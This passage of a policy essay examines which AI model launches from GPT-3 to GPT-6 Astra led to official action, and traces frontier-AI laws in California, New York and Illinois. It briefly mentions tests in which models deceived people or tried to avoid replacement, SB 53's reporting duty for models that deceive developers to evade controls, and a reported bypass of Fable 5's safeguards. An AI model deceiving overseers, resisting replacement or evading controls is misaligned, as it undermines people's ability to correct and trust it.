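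His account also explains why the numbers of hearings and regulations stayed well above their old levels after online interest collapsed. Officials who have set up an AI committee or a testing institute keep producing work about AI even when the public has stopped talking about it.

The polls fit the middle of the cycle less well. Downs expected people to lose interest in a problem that was still there, whereas Gallup's respondents became less likely to think that AI was harmful. That looks more like reassurance, since the warnings of 2023 had been severe and nothing terrible had followed for most people.

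His third condition, that the subject must become dull, is where AI differs most from the environmental worries he had in mind. Companies keep releasing models, and each release may start the cycle again before the previous cycle has finished. The return of concern in Gallup's 2026 figures is consistent with that, but growing worry about jobs, which isn't tied to any launch, could also explain it. The increase was largest among adults under 30, whose share saying AI does more harm than good rose by similar amounts in both years, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

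## What separated the launches that changed policy from those that did not

Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, companies released a model that set a new record on Epoch's index about every seven weeks, and officials reacted to very few of these models. Three of the seven launches in the table, GPT-3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, led to no clear official act of their own, which makes them a useful comparison for the other four.

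| Launch | Place on the trend | Who could try it | Harm or threat | Who raised the alarm | Policy direction | First official act | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Large step, about on trend | Developers on a waiting list | Little that the public noticed | Hardly anyone | None | None | None |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Unknown | Anyone, free | Cheating, lost jobs | Writers, journalists | Rules for AI | House hearing, March 2023 | Italy's block, China's generative AI rules |
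| GPT-4, March 2023 | On METR's long-run trend | Subscribers, some developers | Loss of control over its successors | Pause-letter signatories, then company heads | Oversight of the largest models | White House meeting, May 2023 | Biden's reporting duty, EU duties for large models |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | No record; cost on trend or up to a year ahead | Anyone, free | Nvidia's losses, a Chinese rival | Investors, then Congress | Competition with China | Bill to ban it from federal devices, February | Pentagon ban |
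| GPT-5, August 2025 | On trend | Anyone, free | None | Nobody | Against strict rules | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Level with its best rival overall, about seven months ahead at building exploits | About 50 organisations | Attacks on banks and software | Anthropic | Testing before release | Treasury meeting, same day | Ban on its successors, soon lifted |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's first "critical" rating for hacking | Customers, without its full hacking abilities | Attacks on protected systems | OpenAI | Testing, already planned | None | None |

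The split between ChatGPT and GPT-4 is partly guesswork, because their effects overlapped.

### Which conditions sort the launches

A model's place on the trend doesn't explain which launches changed policy. OpenAI's o1 was the clearest jump on the index, but it isn't in the table because officials hardly noticed it. R1 roughly matched o1 about six weeks later and alarmed Washington.

Public access could explain why ChatGPT and R1 changed policy, but GPT-5 was also public and didn't change policy, while Mythos Preview did even though almost nobody could use it. A briefing can evidently alarm an official as much as trying the model would. A market crash is also persuasive, but only R1 caused one.

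A developer's warning isn't enough by itself to change policy. In 2025 OpenAI warned that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and was close to being able to help novices. New York state senator Gounardes cited that warning in support of his bill (*Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025), but federal officials don't seem to have acted on it. Anthropic's warning a year later probably carried more weight because the company gave up sales when issuing it.

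The presence of a concrete threat explains the difference better, since all four launches that led to official acts came with one. But the biological threat and the danger that Astra would help hackers were also concrete, and neither led to a new official act. Officials were already setting up a process for testing models when Astra came out, so a ready proposal can also let them handle a launch without a new act.

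Ready proposals matter more for what happens after a launch. Italy and China could build on existing rules, and Congress could attach a ban on DeepSeek to a defence act. Where officials had no proposal ready, as in Congress in 2023, a launch led to hearings.

Officials acted fastest when a launch threatened something their office already had the job of protecting. The Garante protects personal data, and the Treasury and the central banks watch over lenders. GPT-5 created no new problem for any office. Governments took seven months to produce their main responses to GPT-4, perhaps because no office was responsible for the dangers of future models.

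Seven launches are too few to establish this explanation. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so several rules will fit the seven outcomes equally well, and anyone who picks a rule after seeing the outcomes will find one that fits.

### What became of the measures of 2023

Trump revoked Biden's executive order less than fifteen months after it was issued. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, points out that this ended the Commerce Department's scheme for collecting companies' red-team results, which could have revealed the kind of risk that alarmed the administration in 2026. The loss mattered less in April than it might have because Anthropic voluntarily told officials about Mythos Preview, but it would matter more if a company did not come forward.

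The summits continued, but their purpose changed. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley led to the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. In a speech that month, quoted by the R Street Institute, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

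Also in February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, who had mocked Sunak for announcing risks without binding rules, was now technology secretary. His department told the institute to focus on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. But the institute kept testing models, so Britain could check some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview for itself.

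The part of the European Union's AI Act that owed most to product launches took effect before the older duties for high-risk uses. The duties for general-purpose models, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 did most to shape, have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties date from the Commission's 2021 proposal, before any of the launches that moved policy. They were due to apply in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

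Launch-driven measures don't seem to be especially short-lived. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for comparison, dealt with discrimination by automated systems, a concern much older than ChatGPT. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it.

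How long a measure lasts seems to depend more on its legal form than on its origin. A president can quickly revoke a predecessor's order, but a legislature has to vote to weaken a statute. An institute with staff and a budget can survive a change of government, though it may have to change its name and aims.

### Three state laws and what their authors cited

If legislators would have regulated the largest developers anyway, some laws should show no sign of a launch's influence. California, New York and Illinois provide a rough test. Their laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under it, a company with over $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish its plan for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents to the state.

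California's law, SB 53, grew out of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have set up a state board to oversee the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a better approach. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, thirteen days before DeepSeek released R1. The experts reported in June, and Newsom signed the law on 29 September. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) described it as building on their recommendations.

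California's SB 53 opens with sixteen findings about why the state needs the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators named no launch in them and cited the experts' report and their own hearings as evidence that AI models were becoming more capable.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for members before a vote, lists o3, R1 and two others as examples of frontier models. It also describes tests in which models deceived people or tried to avoid replacement. The committee's staff used these examples to show members a trend and didn't present any one release as the reason for the bill.

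The analysis also shows how much ordinary bargaining shaped the law. Wiener dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million in response to objections, not to a product launch.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) dates the proposal to 5 March 2025 and its passage into law to 19 December. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025) traces the act to lessons from the failure of SB 1047. Legislators then rewrote it to match California's law more closely, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats several of California's findings almost word for word. New York's law is stricter on some points. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and they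 pay for a new state office to enforce the law.

Illinois is the hardest case, because its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to the model as proof that the dangers weren't theoretical (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He also mentioned an attack on a water utility and a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired.

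The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), an earlier bill with much the same content, was already before the House in February. Senators held two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills and negotiated with the companies in private. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) quotes the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, who explained the hurry by pointing to how fast ChatGPT, launched more than three years earlier, had reached 100 million users. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers said they were going ahead because Congress had failed to act.

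SB 315 went from announcement to the governor's signature in under eight weeks. Mythos Preview may have sped it up, but legislators also had two finished laws to copy and the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Illinois went further than the other states by requiring annual independent audits, the kind of measure that Wiener had given up in California. Connecticut passed its own frontier model requirements in 2026, after three years of debate and a veto threat against a separate framework that nearly passed in 2024, according to IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*.

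These laws appear to have come from steady legislative work, but the launches influenced them indirectly. Gounardes and the California committee both relied on the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. State law also retains the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. Wiener wrote SB 1047 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made large general-purpose models a political subject. Once a subject is on the agenda, legislators can keep working on it without a new shock, but the laws in these three states are not evidence that legislators would have taken it up without the first one.

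Congress could still override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three laws. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite would let stronger state laws stand.

The same article says the bill was introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, while Crowell & Moring says it was introduced in June. If July is right, the breach may have affected when the bill was introduced, but two days is too short to write such a bill.

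### The case for relying on launches

Launches have an advantage over disasters as triggers for policy change because nobody has to get hurt. They also recur every few weeks, so an official who ignores one will soon get another chance to act. Frequent releases also give institutions time to adjust, as Altman told Congress in 2023.

Mythos Preview is the best example of a launch that changed policy. Anthropic announced the model's danger before attackers had access to it, and companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used it to repair their own software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think those companies may have needed only a few weeks' head start. Between March and the end of June, the government set up a voluntary testing process.

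The next case could be harder. A software company can send out a repair within days, but a country that learns an AI model has a dangerous ability in biology needs vaccines, protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases, which take far longer to prepare. If the model has open weights, nobody can recall it. The warning from a launch lasts roughly from the announcement until anyone can use the model, so it helps mainly with problems that people can fix in that time.

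### Unpredictable and improvised responses

Someone who wants a particular policy can't count on the next launch to produce it. R1 and Mythos Preview both raised fears about national security, but members of Congress called for lighter rules for American companies after R1, while the government cut off access to an American company's best models after Mythos Preview. GPT-5 encouraged officials who thought the danger was exaggerated.

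The June ban shows how much officials improvised. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. Hendrix cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the directive came after Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a flaw that Anthropic called narrow.

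A week earlier, Trump had issued a memorandum saying that no company should be able to switch off an AI system the American armed forces depend on. Hendrix observes that the government then made Anthropic switch off one that allied governments depended on.

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some company executives told *Politico* the administration's ad hoc controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Executives usually complain about regulation, but their wish for a formal framework is more telling than most such complaints because many in the industry had backed Trump for his promise to leave AI alone.

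Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect improvisation to favour the military and the intelligence agencies, because they have technical staff and civilian agencies don't. But the military and the intelligence agencies prefer secrecy and have little experience of regulating companies at home. They might respond to a dangerous open-weight model by banning all open-weight models, because nobody would have prepared tests to tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones.

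Launches also lose influence with repetition, as the muted official response to Astra suggests. Because developers choose when to announce a model and how frightening to make it sound, critics can dismiss their warnings as self-interested. After the June ban, Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for what had happened to Anthropic.

### Models that stay inside companies

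A launch can't draw officials' attention to a model that hasn't been released. Companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that rules triggered by release miss the dangers that arise in that period. If the best internal model improves by 15 points a year and a company holds each model back for six months, its best public model is 7.5 points behind. At 29 points a year, the recent rate on Anthropic's own index, the gap is 14.5 points. The public would also see fewer steps in this progress if companies never released some models.

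SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This gives officials regular information that doesn't depend on a launch. But the companies assess themselves, and the summaries are confidential, so voters and journalists won't learn of a problem in time to press for action. An amendment removed these assessments from what companies must publish, according to the committee's analysis.

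The law also would not require companies to report every accident. It covers loss of control that kills or injures someone, theft of a model that leads to death or injury, catastrophes with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach caused none of these harms, so OpenAI would have had to report it to the state only if its agents had deceived the company in that way.
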